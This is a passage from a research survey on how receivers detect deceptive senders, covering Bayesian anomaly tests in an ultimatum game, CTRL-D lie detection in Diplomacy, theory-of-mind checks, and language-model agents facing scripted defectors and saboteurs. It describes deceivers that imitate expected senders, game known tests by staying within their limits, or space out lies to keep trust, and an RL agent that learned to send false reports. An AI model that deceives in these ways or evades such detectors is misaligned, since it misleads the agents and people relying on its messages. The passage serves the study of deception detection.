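A receiver that uses Bayes' rule to judge a sender must first list the kinds of sender it might face. It then divides all of its belief among them, however badly they fit the evidence. If the real sender's kind isn't on the list, the receiver can become confident in whichever listed kind fits least badly. An agent can only model others that reason less deeply than it does, so the list never includes an opponent that reasons more deeply.

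The receiver can still notice signs that its model of the sender is wrong. Suppose the tiger moves every round, both agents hear correctly 85% of the time, and the receiver considers only friends. A friend's message should match the growl the receiver heard 74.5% of the time, or about 15 times in 20 rounds. If 11 or fewer match, the receiver can suspect that its list of possible senders is incomplete, even if it has no idea what the sender wants. A friend would produce this few matches about 5% of the time, and a foe that lies in half the rounds would do so 75% of the time.

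### Testing for behaviour that no expected sender would produce

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) adds tests of this kind to the interactive POMDP. Its agents make offers and moves instead of sending messages, but a receiver still has to infer from these what kind of agent it faces.

The main example is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way. If it refuses, both get nothing.

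The receiver considers three kinds of sender, none of which models the receiver. One makes random offers. The other two want to keep some of the money, at least 0.1 for one and at least 0.5 for the other, so they start with an offer close to 0 and raise it only when the receiver refuses. The receiver should refuse low offers from these two, because that raises the next offer. Refusing a random sender doesn't affect its later offers, so the receiver should accept whatever it gets.

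A sender that reasons one layer deeper than the receiver can exploit this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the two senders with a minimum would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. The low offers don't look suspicious under Bayes' rule, because a random sender is exactly as likely to offer 0.1 twelve times in a row as to make any other specific series of twelve offers.

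Twelve identical offers are nevertheless untypical of a random sender, whose offers usually vary. After each round, the receiver therefore runs two tests on every kind of sender on its list:

- The *typicality test* simulates 200 series of offers from that kind of sender and compresses each with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive series compress more than varied ones. The real offers fail if they compress unusually well or unusually badly compared with the simulated ones.
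- The *reward test* simulates how much the receiver should have earned from that kind of sender by now. The sender fails if the receiver's actual total is unusually low or high.

The parameters *δ* (for typicality) and *ω* (for reward) set how strict the tests are. At 0.1, the result has to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulations, and at 0.3, between the 30th and 70th.

If a kind of sender fails either test, the receiver rules it out permanently. Once the receiver has ruled out all three kinds, it stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and refuses every later offer. Game theorists call this policy a *grim trigger*. The policy leaves both agents with nothing, but a sender that can predict it has a reason to make better offers.

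### What the tests are worth in the ultimatum game

With *δ* at 0.1 and *ω* at 0.3, the tests reduced the ratio of the deceiver's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. This doesn't mean that the receiver always earned more. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, and the receiver's average payoff per round depended on whom it faced:

| Sender | Without the tests | With the tests |
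|---|---|---|
| Deceiver that wants to keep at least 0.1 | 0.1 | Up to about 0.2 |
| Deceiver that wants to keep at least 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only when *δ* and *ω* are both 0.1 |
| Sender that really is random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at loose settings, less at strict ones |

A deceiver that wants to keep half the money can't imitate a random sender for long, because random offers average 0.5 and would gain it nothing. It soon fails the tests, and the refusals that follow cost both agents money. The receiver deters the deceiver but earns nothing extra.

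The last row shows the chance of a false accusation, in which the receiver wrongly rules out a random sender. This chance stayed below 50% at the loosest settings but came close to 100% at strict ones. The design of the tests makes such mistakes likely. If the limits are the 10th and 90th percentiles, a random sender's total falls outside them about a fifth of the time. The receiver also checks again every round and never reverses its decision.

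On these figures, the receiver gains at most 0.1 per round against a deceiver and loses at least 0.1 against a random sender. The tests would therefore raise the receiver's average payoff only if more than half of the senders were deceivers.

### A deceiver that meets a better one

The other game is zero-sum. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, and the row player wins the amount in that cell from the column player. One of two payoff tables applies for all 12 rounds. The column player doesn't know which, and neither player sees the payoffs until the end.

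| | Game 1: left | Game 1: middle | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: middle | Game 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the players are in Game 1 and the row player knows it. The row player's choices are the only evidence the column player gets, so they work like messages. A row player with a reasoning depth of 0 picks the top row because it wins more on average against an opponent who chooses at random. A column player with a depth of 1 infers from this choice that they are playing Game 1 and picks the middle column, so neither player wins anything.

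A row player with a depth of 2 picks the bottom row, as an honest player would in Game 2. This fools the column player, who picks the left column. A column player with a depth of 3 expects the trick and picks the right column instead.

| Row player | Column player | Choices in Game 1 | Row player's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Top, middle | 0 |
| Depth 2 | Depth 1 | Bottom, left | 4 |
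| Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Bottom, right | −2 |
| Depth 2, with the test | Depth 3 | Top, middle | 0 |

These are the payoffs once both players have settled on their choices. In the simulations, the gap between the payoffs of the fooled column player and the deceiver averaged 7 points, close to the 8 expected from the table.

In the last row, the deceiver has the test. It expects a column player that it can fool, so a run of choices of the right column is untypical. Because the payoffs are hidden, it can use only the typicality test, in a simpler form that compares how often each move occurs with how often it should:

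|*f(a)* − *p(a)*| ≤ *δp(a)*

where *f(a)* is how often the opponent has chosen move *a*, and *p(a)* is how often the expected opponent would choose it. When the column player fails, the row player switches to the row with the best worst case. That is the top row, which brings at least 0, while the bottom row can bring −2. The column player's best reply is the middle column, so both get 0.

So the test protects a deceiver from a better deceiver, and the defence happens to be honest play. The original victim, the column player with a depth of 1, would be harder to protect. In Game 1, the row player can pick the bottom row every time, just as an honest player would in Game 2. This behaviour is perfectly typical of a player on the victim's list, and the victim can't see its own losses until the game is over.

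### A deceiver that knows the tests

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows how the tests work and can predict when it will fail them. In the ultimatum game, the deceiver poses as a random sender, but varies its offers so that they don't compress too well and makes enough generous ones to keep the receiver's total within the limits. When staying within the limits no longer benefits it, it makes offers that fail the tests and accepts that the game is over. Alon and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it.

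Calculated roughly, the reward test makes such a deceiver give the receiver far more than it otherwise would. Twelve random offers add up to 6 on average, and to at least about 4.6 in 90% of games. With *ω* at 0.1, a deceiver could therefore pass by giving the receiver 4.6 in total, or 0.38 per round, compared with 0.1 per round without the tests. In a game of 120 rounds, it would have to give about 0.46 per round, because the average of more random offers varies less.

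The punishment deters less as the game nears its end, and not at all in the last round. Alon and colleagues recognize that the receiver also needs a defence against a last-minute betrayal. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, an earlier version of the work, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) add that the receiver's defensive policy is itself a pattern that deeper reasoners can manipulate, but still expect the policy to limit exploitation.

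A failed test shows only that the sender isn't one the receiver expected. An honest but erratic sender can fail, and so can one more generous than the receiver predicted. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a degree of fit, so that the receiver doesn't respond to a small anomaly with permanent refusal.

### Offers that look too good

A receiver can also ask what each side would gain from an offer. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Diplomacy, a board game where seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. A player can promise to support another's army and attack it instead.

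Their method, called CTRL-D, first translates a message into a proposal: what the sender wants the receiver to do, and what the sender promises to do in return. It then estimates how good different outcomes would be for each player, using the value function of Cicero, an AI agent that Meta trained to play Diplomacy at a human level. From these estimates it calculates three numbers:

- *Bait* is how much the receiver gains by agreeing if the sender keeps its promise.
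- *Switch* is how much worse off the receiver is, having agreed, if the sender breaks its promise.
- *Edge* is how much the sender gains from the receiver's agreement if the sender breaks its promise.

In symbols, with *u* for a player's estimated reward, *r* for the receiver and *s* for the sender, these are

Bait = *uᵣ*(agree, keep) − *uᵣ*(own plan, keep)

Switch = *uᵣ*(agree, keep) − *uᵣ*(agree, break)

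Edge = *uₛ*(agree, break) − *uₛ*(own plan, break)

The stag hunt between Artemis and Calliope illustrates the bait, the switch and the edge. Artemis proposes that both hunt stag, and Calliope would otherwise hunt rabbits. The bait is 9 − 8 = 1, the switch is 9 − 0 = 9, and the edge is 8 − 7 = 1. The positive edge is another form of Aumann's objection.

When all three numbers are large, the sender would benefit from lying but isn't necessarily doing so. CTRL-D therefore feeds the numbers and a numerical representation of the message's wording into a small neural network, which determines whether to flag the message.

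### Results in Diplomacy

Wongkamjan and colleagues used 12 games from a dataset that Peskov and colleagues published in 2020, in which players marked which of their own messages were lies. The games contain 17,289 messages, including 842 lies. They tested on 1,000 messages that they hadn't used for training, 80 of which were lies.

Two methods that used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, served as baselines for CTRL-D. In the first, Llama received the board, the message and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender, and classified the message as deceptive or not. In the second, Llama compared the promised orders with the predicted ones, and the method flagged the message if at least as many orders differed as agreed. *Recall* is the share of lies that a method flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are lies.

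| Method | Recall | Precision | Honest messages flagged, out of 920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 24% | 95% | 1 |
| CTRL-D, with proposals corrected by hand | 30% | 96% | 1 |
| Llama, asked directly | 55% | 9.5% | 412 |
| Llama, comparing orders | 6.5% | 15% | About 30 |

When asked directly, Llama flagged more than half of the lies, but it also flagged 45% of the honest messages. A flag therefore raised the probability of a lie only from 8% to just under 10%. Many of its mistakes came from relying too heavily on Cicero's predictions. A player usually has several reasonable moves, so they may honestly promise one that Cicero didn't predict.

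CTRL-D made 20 accusations, and 19 were right. With so few accusations, its true precision could be well below 95%. It missed 61 lies, and in 41 of these it had found no proposal to evaluate. The missed lies included other kinds, such as false excuses and pretended loyalty. Its one false accusation was against a German player who promised not to interfere with a Russian move. Because CTRL-D looks for temptation, it can be expected to wrongly accuse some players who, like this one, could gain by breaking a promise but keep it.

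In a second test, Wongkamjan and colleagues used messages from a much larger collection of games between people and Cicero. The players hadn't marked their lies, so reviewers compared the flagged promises with the orders the senders finally gave. The reviewers could have mistaken an honest change of plan for a lie. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, with a precision of 73%. Llama flagged 6.6% when it compared orders, with a precision of 28%, and 41% when asked directly, which was too many for the reviewers to check.

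Llama's poor results don't show that language models in general are bad at this. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, trained Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, to find the two evil players among five in a simplified version of the game Avalon. In the training examples, a player considers what would explain each other player's behaviour if they were good and if they were evil. When it strongly suspects another player, it also considers what that player wants it to believe.

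On 25 new games, the best trained version did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. Language models had written nearly all the dialogue for the training games, using tactics the researchers assigned, so the detector could have learned to recognize artificial lies. But the trained versions also beat the untrained model on 20 games between people. Saad and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the detectors accused fewer honest players.

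The task is also easier than in Diplomacy in one respect, because the detector knows that exactly two players are evil and that good players never sabotage a mission. If a mission fails, at least one team member must be evil, whatever anyone says.

### How the sender reacts to the receiver's strategy

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, classify an agent's environment, which may be another agent, by how it reacts to the first agent's private strategy. They do not model the other side's beliefs.

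Their example is a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers. In each round, the machine hides a reward behind one lever, and the player gets it by choosing that lever. The same payoffs apply when a sender chooses whether to tell the truth or lie and a receiver chooses whether to believe the message or reverse it.

The player tries two strategies for 1,000 rounds each. In one, it flips a coin every time. In the other, it pulls each lever 500 times by a fixed rule. It pulls each lever about equally often either way, so an ordinary machine should pay out the same. A machine that can anticipate the player's strategy can exploit the fixed rule but not the coin. Ortega and Legg model the machine's choice as

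*P(z)* ∝ *Q(z)* exp(*βU(z)*)

where *Q(z)* is how often the machine puts the reward behind lever *z* when it doesn't react to the player, and *U(z)* is what the player can then expect to win, given its strategy. This is the softmax rule again, with a starting tendency added. The sign of *β* shows whether the machine is helping or harming the player, and its size shows how strongly the machine can react. If the starting tendency is 40% for one lever and 60% for the other, the player wins this often:

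| Machine | *β* | Coin flips | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Friendly | 1 | 50% | 72% |
| Hostile | −1 | 50% | 28% |
| Very hostile | −2 | 50% | 13% |

The player should be predictable with a friendly machine and unpredictable with a hostile one. To find out which it faces, the player has to be predictable for a while, and it loses rewards during that time if the machine is hostile. With *β* at −1, the player loses about 0.22 of a reward per round, and its win rate takes about 20 rounds to fall two standard deviations below 50%.

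This definition of a foe differs from one based on opposed rewards. A sender that always lies counts as indifferent, because it keeps lying even when the receiver starts reversing its messages. A sender that responds to the reversal by switching to the truth counts as hostile.

Ortega and Legg suggest two ways to use past play to detect whether the environment is reacting to the agent. The agent can treat *β* as unknown and update a probability distribution over it by Bayes' rule, or it can measure whether the environment's choices still depend on the agent's private strategy after accounting for the agent's actual moves. If they do, the environment can somehow anticipate the strategy, but the agent has to look at its rewards to see whether this helps or harms it.

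The formal model covers a single round. Learning *β* over many rounds requires a further assumption, for example that the environment's attitude stays the same. A foe that builds trust before betraying the receiver violates this assumption, because it looks friendly while it is helping.

### Asking "What would I do in its place?"

In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023), the receiver uses itself as the model of an honest sender. Piazza and Behzadan simulate a team that has to cover as much of a grid as possible, and each agent tells the others what it observes. One agent serves only its own interests and has learned to send messages that mislead the rest.

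When a message arrives, the receiver works out what it would do if it had made the reported observation. It then watches what the sender does and calculates

*V*(reported observation, receiver's choice) − *V*(reported observation, sender's action)

where *V* is the receiver's own estimate of how good an action is. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the sender's action doesn't fit its message. A tiger-game sender that says "left" and then opens the left-hand door would fail this check, even if the receiver had never thought about foes.

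Trust starts at 1, meaning full trust, and changes after every step. An action that fits the message raises trust by *s* times the share of past actions that fitted, and one that doesn't fit lowers it by *s* times the share that didn't. Piazza and Behzadan set *s* to 3.7 in their experiment. If trust must stay between 0 and 1, a sender with a good record regains it quickly. When 90% of its actions have fitted, one that doesn't lowers trust by 0.37, but the next one that does brings it back to 1. An adversary could therefore mislead the team on about one step in ten and keep most of its influence.

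In a test with one self-interested agent and three cooperative ones, the team covered about as much of the grid with the check as with a neural network trained to filter out suspicious messages. The check needs no extra training. The network stopped working once the cooperative agents changed their messages, because it had learned what the old ones looked like.

However, the check works only if the agents all follow the same policy, or have access to one another's, and can see what the others do. They must also send observations in a form the others can evaluate. In the experiment, Piazza and Behzadan also assumed that a trusted third party could confirm each agent's location. A friendly agent with different equipment or a different plan might look dishonest because it does something sensible that the receiver wouldn't have done.

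### What each method needs and misses

Of the four methods, only CTRL-D can flag a sender's first lie before the receiver acts on it. The others need a record of past behaviour, so a hostile sender can evade them by staying honest until the stakes are high. High stakes tend to increase the switch and the edge, and CTRL-D can detect that increase without such a record. But it needs an explicit proposal and a good estimate of what every outcome is worth, and few settings outside games provide both.

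The methods' false accusation rates aren't directly comparable because Alon and colleagues count honest senders that the receiver wrongly rules out at any point in a game, while Wongkamjan and colleagues count individual messages wrongly flagged as deceptive. If its mistakes were independent, a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest messages would flag about 18% of honest senders at least once in 20 messages.

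| Method | What the receiver must know | What it misses | Which honest senders it accuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality and reward tests | How each expected sender behaves and what it should earn from each | A foe that imitates an expected sender closely enough | Nearly half of random senders or fewer at the loosest settings, almost all at the strictest |
| CTRL-D | What is on offer and what each outcome is worth to both sides | Lies without a clear proposal, and about three quarters of all lies in the test | 1 honest message in 920, from a sender with a motive to lie |
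| Reaction to private strategy | Its own strategy and a record of how the sender responded | A foe that doesn't react, or one that is still building trust | Senders whose behaviour happens to change when the receiver's strategy does |
| Comparison with the receiver's own choices | The sender's policy and actions | Lies that fit the sender's actions, and occasional lies by a sender with a good record | Friends that would act differently from the receiver |

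## When a receiver should listen, and what misplaced trust costs

A receiver that has estimated how likely the sender is to be a friend must still decide whether to act on the message. Suppose the receiver must open one of two doors, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either, and the receiver's only goal is to choose the safe one. The sender knows where the tiger is. A share *p* of senders are friends that tell the truth, and the rest are foes that always lie. The receiver also hears one growl, which indicates the tiger's door correctly with probability *q*.

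### How many friends make listening worthwhile

A receiver that believes every message is right with probability *p*, and one that goes only by the growl is right with probability *q*. Combining the two by Bayes' rule sounds better than either, but it isn't if at least half of all senders are friends. When the message and the growl agree, the receiver has nothing to decide. When they conflict, it should follow whichever is more reliable. It therefore always opens the door that the more reliable source points to, and it is right with probability max(*p*, *q*). For a receiver that hears with 85% accuracy:

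| Share of friends | Right if it believes every message | Right if it ignores messages | Right if it combines both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 85% | 95% |
| 30% | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| 60% | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% | 85% | 95% |

So listening helps the receiver only if more than 85% of senders are friends, or very few are. With 60% friends, as in the earlier example, the message either raises the receiver's certainty from 85% to 89% or lowers it to 79%. The receiver opens the same door in both cases, so the message doesn't improve its choice.

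In the top row, the receiver does best by taking every message to mean its opposite. This works whenever the share of friends is below 1 − *q*, here 15%. But foes that plan ahead won't keep lying to a receiver that reverses their messages. If 5% of senders are friends, the foes only have to tell the truth about 11% of the time to make 15% of all messages true, and the receiver then gains nothing by reversing them. Against foes that adapt, the receiver is right with probability max(*p*, *q*) however few friends there are.

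The 85% threshold also assumes that friends never make mistakes. If senders hear correctly 95% of the time and foes report the opposite of what they heard, the threshold rises to 89%. If senders hear no better than the receiver, a single message can never be more reliable than the growl the receiver hears itself.

More senders lower the threshold if each is a friend or a foe independently of the others. With two such senders, the receiver should follow them when both contradict the growl, provided that more than 70% of senders are friends. If the two senders are always both friends or both foes, the second message adds no information and the threshold stays at 85%.

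### Unequal stakes

In the usual tiger game, the receiver can also listen, for a reward of −1, so it should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure. A single growl can't make it that sure, but a message that agrees with the growl can if more than about 61% of senders are friends. With 70% friends, a receiver that uses messages gets 1.1 on average, and one that ignores them gets −1. So a message can be useful when the receiver has the option to wait, even if it would be useless when the receiver has to choose a door.

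The thresholds also change if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. This is the subject of signal detection theory, which *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* introduces with an animal that hears leaves rustle and can't tell whether the cause is the wind or a predator. Its best response depends on how common predators are and on what it gains or loses in each case. For a message that contradicts the receiver's own evidence, the rule is to follow it if

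*p* / (1 − *p*) > *q* / (1 − *q*) × (loss from wrongly following it) / (loss from wrongly ignoring it)

Suppose the animal loses 1 by fleeing from nothing and 5 by staying when there is a predator. Its senses are right 85% of the time, and predators are present half the time. If its senses suggest safety but another animal sends an alarm, it should flee if more than 53% of senders are friends. If its senses suggest danger but the other animal signals that all is well, it should stay only if more than 97% are friends. When the share of friends is between those two figures, foes can deceive it with false alarms but not with false reassurance.

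A receiver may also be able to find out what kind of sender it faces. *Cooperating to show that you care* compares receivers that trust everyone, trust nobody or look for signs of trustworthiness first. Suppose trusting a friend brings 10, trusting a foe brings 0 and not trusting brings 3. Trusting everyone is then better than trusting nobody if more than 30% of senders are friends. At exactly 30%, both policies bring an average of 3, while a receiver that could identify every friend would average 5.1. At 90%, identifying every friend would raise the average only from 9, for trusting everyone, to 9.3. Checking is therefore most useful when trusting everyone and trusting nobody bring about the same payoff.

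### One manipulative agent in a team

The thresholds above describe one receiver making one choice. In a group, an unreliable member can also disrupt coordination among the others. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) gave an early demonstration of this in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learn their own messages. They trained teams on three grid tasks: visiting every free cell of a cluttered map, doing the same in one half of a divided map, and reaching separate goals without colliding. Each agent saw only its surroundings and exchanged messages with nearby agents.

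They then replaced one member with an agent that cared only about its own reward, and let it learn while the rest of the team stayed as it was. Finally, they let the team learn again. The table gives the average reward of each cooperative agent, with the self-interested agent's reward in brackets:

| Task | Full team, no messages | Full team, messages | Self-interested agent silent | Self-interested agent sends messages | After the team retrains |
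|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered map | 63.2 | 67.1 | 58.6 (45.5) | 45.6 (103.7) | 60.8 (32.9) |
| Divided map | 38.9 | 52.9 | 47.5 (27.6) | 34.8 (90.9) | 50.8 (10.4) |
| Separate goals | 22.4 | 29.1 | 28.0 (17.8) | 8.9 (37.7) | 27.1 (5.6) |

In all three tasks, the manipulated team did worse than a full team that had never communicated. The team lost much less when its self-interested member was silent, so most of the damage came from the messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a separate network to translate messages back into observations. The translations showed that the cooperative agents reported accurately and the self-interested one sent false information, although nobody had programmed it to lie. When they put the self-interested agent in a separate half of the map, where it didn't compete with the others, its messages no longer affected the rewards.

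Retraining restored most of the team's reward and left the manipulator with less than it had received without sending messages. But only the team learned in this last phase, while the manipulator kept sending messages suited to the old team. The result therefore doesn't show how the retrained team would cope with an agent that could invent new lies. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the joint training of both sides for later work.

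### One constant defector among language models

Language models can respond to a liar without retraining, because they can read the record of earlier rounds. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested whether they do. Computer scientists call a member of a network *Byzantine* if it may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. The experiment's Byzantine agent was a script that announced "stag" every round and then hunted hare.

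Four players, each a different model, played a stag hunt for five rounds. In every round, each player broadcast one word and then chose stag or hare. If all four hunted stag, each got 10. Otherwise the stag hunters got nothing. A hare hunter got 3 whatever the others did. A player should therefore hunt stag only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will. If those three decide independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each has to be at least 67% likely to do so.

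Without the script, all four players hunted stag in 77% of rounds. With it, they never did, but that follows from the rules, since one hare hunter ruins the hunt. Of the other players, 98% hunted stag in the first round, 43% in the second, and still 38% in the fifth. They averaged 1.5 points per round, half what they would have earned by ignoring every message and hunting hare.

A player can reasonably try again after one failure. Suppose the player starts with a 10% belief that the group contains a constant defector, and otherwise expects 77% of hunts to succeed. After one failure, the next hunt still has a 52% chance of success, well above the 30% needed to make hunting worthwhile. After two failures, the chance falls to 25%, and the player should stop. This calculation favors persistence because it assumes that the other players keep trying and that the player doesn't notice who defected.

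Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 mostly switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 mostly kept trying to cooperate. The models that switched earned 2.42 points per round, while those that kept trying earned 0.45. In the fifth round of one game, Qwen noted that the same player had hunted hare after every cooperative signal, but it took the player's friendly message as a possible sign of growing trust and hunted stag again.

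A script that defected only half the time did less damage. The whole group hunted stag in 12% of rounds, and the other players earned 2.37 points per round. The script earned 2.64, also less than the 3 it could have earned by always hunting hare. A hare hunter in this game gains nothing when others hunt stag, so a self-interested player has no reason to announce "stag" falsely. The experiment therefore resembles sabotage or malfunction more than the self-serving announcement in Aumann's version, where Artemis gains a point if Calliope believes her.

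### Whether agents discount unreliable reports

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) used a more forgiving stag hunt. In its main setting, five copies of the same model spoke in turn, and the hunt succeeded if at least three chose stag. A stag hunter got 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 otherwise, while a hare hunter always got 2. With these payoffs, an agent should choose stag if it thinks each of the others is at least 39% likely to do so.

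A simulator secretly reversed the choices of some agents and had the model write new justifications to match. 97% of hunts succeeded when it reversed one agent in five, but only 12% did when it reversed four in five. The drop is mostly arithmetic, because reversing four of five stag hunters leaves only one. If the agents' original choices had counted, 78% of hunts would still have succeeded. The honest agents became less willing to hunt stag as reversals became more common, but only gradually.

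Liu and colleagues then asked which rule best matched 2,852 choices by honest agents. A rule that weighted all the reports in the current round equally matched 82.9% of the choices. Adding a general impression of the group from earlier rounds raised this to 84.6%. A third rule, which gave more weight to speakers whose past reports had agreed with the outcome, matched 85.0%. Tracking individual speakers therefore explained little more than a general impression of the group did.

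That is only weak evidence that the agents failed to adjust their trust, because they had little reason to distrust the reports. The simulator reversed both the report and the action that counted, so a report of "hare" accurately described that action. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of misleading messages from those of altered actions, and that their rules don't measure trust inside the model. A clearer test would falsify the report and leave the action unchanged.

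### Trust that doesn't affect decisions

Other experiments suggest that language models can often tell reliable agents from unreliable ones. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models tried to pick the most reliable of four peers based on past interactions with them. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, most models were right more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, a much harder set of science questions, two small Qwen models were right 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

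Using knowledge of whom to trust is harder than acquiring it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate a series of projects. Each deal settled five issues, such as budget and location, and needed four of the five votes. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail, but had to make its objections sound like those of a demanding partner. After each game, the agents scored one another, and only these scores carried over to the next.

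One scoring method applies the formula of Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz's counting receiver to good and bad actions, giving older actions less weight. Before this weighting, an agent that has seen eight good actions and two bad ones would assign a trust score of (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.75. The method reliably exposed the saboteur in every condition, and the agents generally identified it within a few games. But without instructions on how to use the scores, they did not do significantly better than agents without scores. With instructions, agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points.

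The scores probably needed explaining because an agent can't decide how to vote from them alone. A deal is worth the same to a voter no matter who proposes it. Knowing who the saboteur is helps mainly when an agent makes its own proposal, since it can then ignore the saboteur's demands and look for a deal that the other four will accept. Sarker and colleagues use the term *trust–agreement gap* for the agreements lost when existing trust is used poorly. They can measure only a lower limit for this gap, because an instruction they didn't try might work better.

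### When suspicion harms the receiver

Distrust can be as badly calibrated as trust. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* shows this in the same 12-round ultimatum game that Alon and colleagues used for their anomaly tests. The simple sender starts with an offer of 0 and raises its offer only after a refusal. A receiver with a reasoning depth of 1 recognizes this sender from the first offer and can then keep refusing until the sender offers half.

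A receiver with a depth of 3 expects the cleverer sender that poses as random, which would open with an offer of 0.1 to 0.4. The simple sender opens with 0 instead, so the receiver wrongly concludes that the offers really are random. It believes that refusing won't improve them and accepts most of what it gets, which gives the sender no reason to offer more. Only a refusal would reveal the mistake, but the receiver thinks refusing is pointless.

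The same receiver needed five rounds on average to recognize a sender that really was random, while the simpler receiver needed two. But when the simulated senders chose their offers less reliably, the slower receiver attributed random offers to a harmless sender making mistakes, so noise alone didn't make it suspicious.

A receiver of messages isn't always trapped in this way. If it ignores the sender in the tiger game, it still hears growls and can check later messages against them. The danger is greatest when the receiver has to take a risk to get the evidence. The anomaly tests are one remedy. Alon is now studying what leads agents to reason too deeply, for instance when they mistake a cooperative task for a competitive one.

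Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measures suspicion by how much agents will pay to check each other's work. Four agents have to escape from a room by entering a four-part password, and each starts with one part. An agent can spend a coin to check another part. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, but if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three agents are copies of the model under test, and the fourth is a script whose reliability Chen controls. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games.

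With a script that was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, from 6.2 to 5.7. In the scenarios where the script sometimes failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the lowest score, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for not acting, not from trusting a wrong answer. This shows that checking isn't automatically the safe choice, though the penalty is a feature of this game and frequent checking may not be harmful elsewhere.

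The models also reacted to the pattern of failures, not just their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the script after two failures in a row, but only 24% after two failures far apart, even though the second failure was more recent in that case. Checking everyone equally would have given the script about 24%. A foe might therefore keep more trust by spacing out its lies. However, Chen's script only made mistakes and had nothing to gain from them, and each scenario with failures had only ten runs.

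### What is lost when honest messages go unheard

How suspicious a receiver should be depends on whether it loses more by believing a deceptive message or by ignoring an honest one. In the two-door game with 85% accurate hearing, ignoring a friend lowers the chance of being right from 100% to 85%, while believing a foe lowers it from 85% to 0%. In El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt, ignoring honest messages is the worse error. A player that wrongly trusts the group loses the 3 points it could have had from hunting hare, while a group that wrongly ignores honest announcements loses 7 points per player.

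The loss can be large in practice. In an earlier version of this game, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with them. It also describes "learned pessimism" in agents that drew lessons from a series of games chosen mainly because defection was their equilibrium. The agents applied those lessons too widely, and their performance fell by 27.4%.

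Agents sometimes ignore honest messages even when no one has deceived them before. When El Mir and colleagues put GPT-4o in the group, it hunted hare in the first round of 8 of 13 games in one set and 4 of 14 in another, before anyone had betrayed it. In one of these games, every player had announced "stag", but GPT-4o took the differences in capitalization as a possible sign of uncertainty.

In groups with no defector, El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each player could see. When players knew that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, the whole group hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the same limits applied but the prompt didn't mention them, the whole group hunted stag in every round. El Mir and colleagues suggest that players who know about hidden messages worry about what the unseen players intend. But the prompt that disclosed the limits also included the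 question "Is it safe to cooperate?", and the other prompt left out the number of players. Either difference could have affected how much the players trusted the messages they saw.
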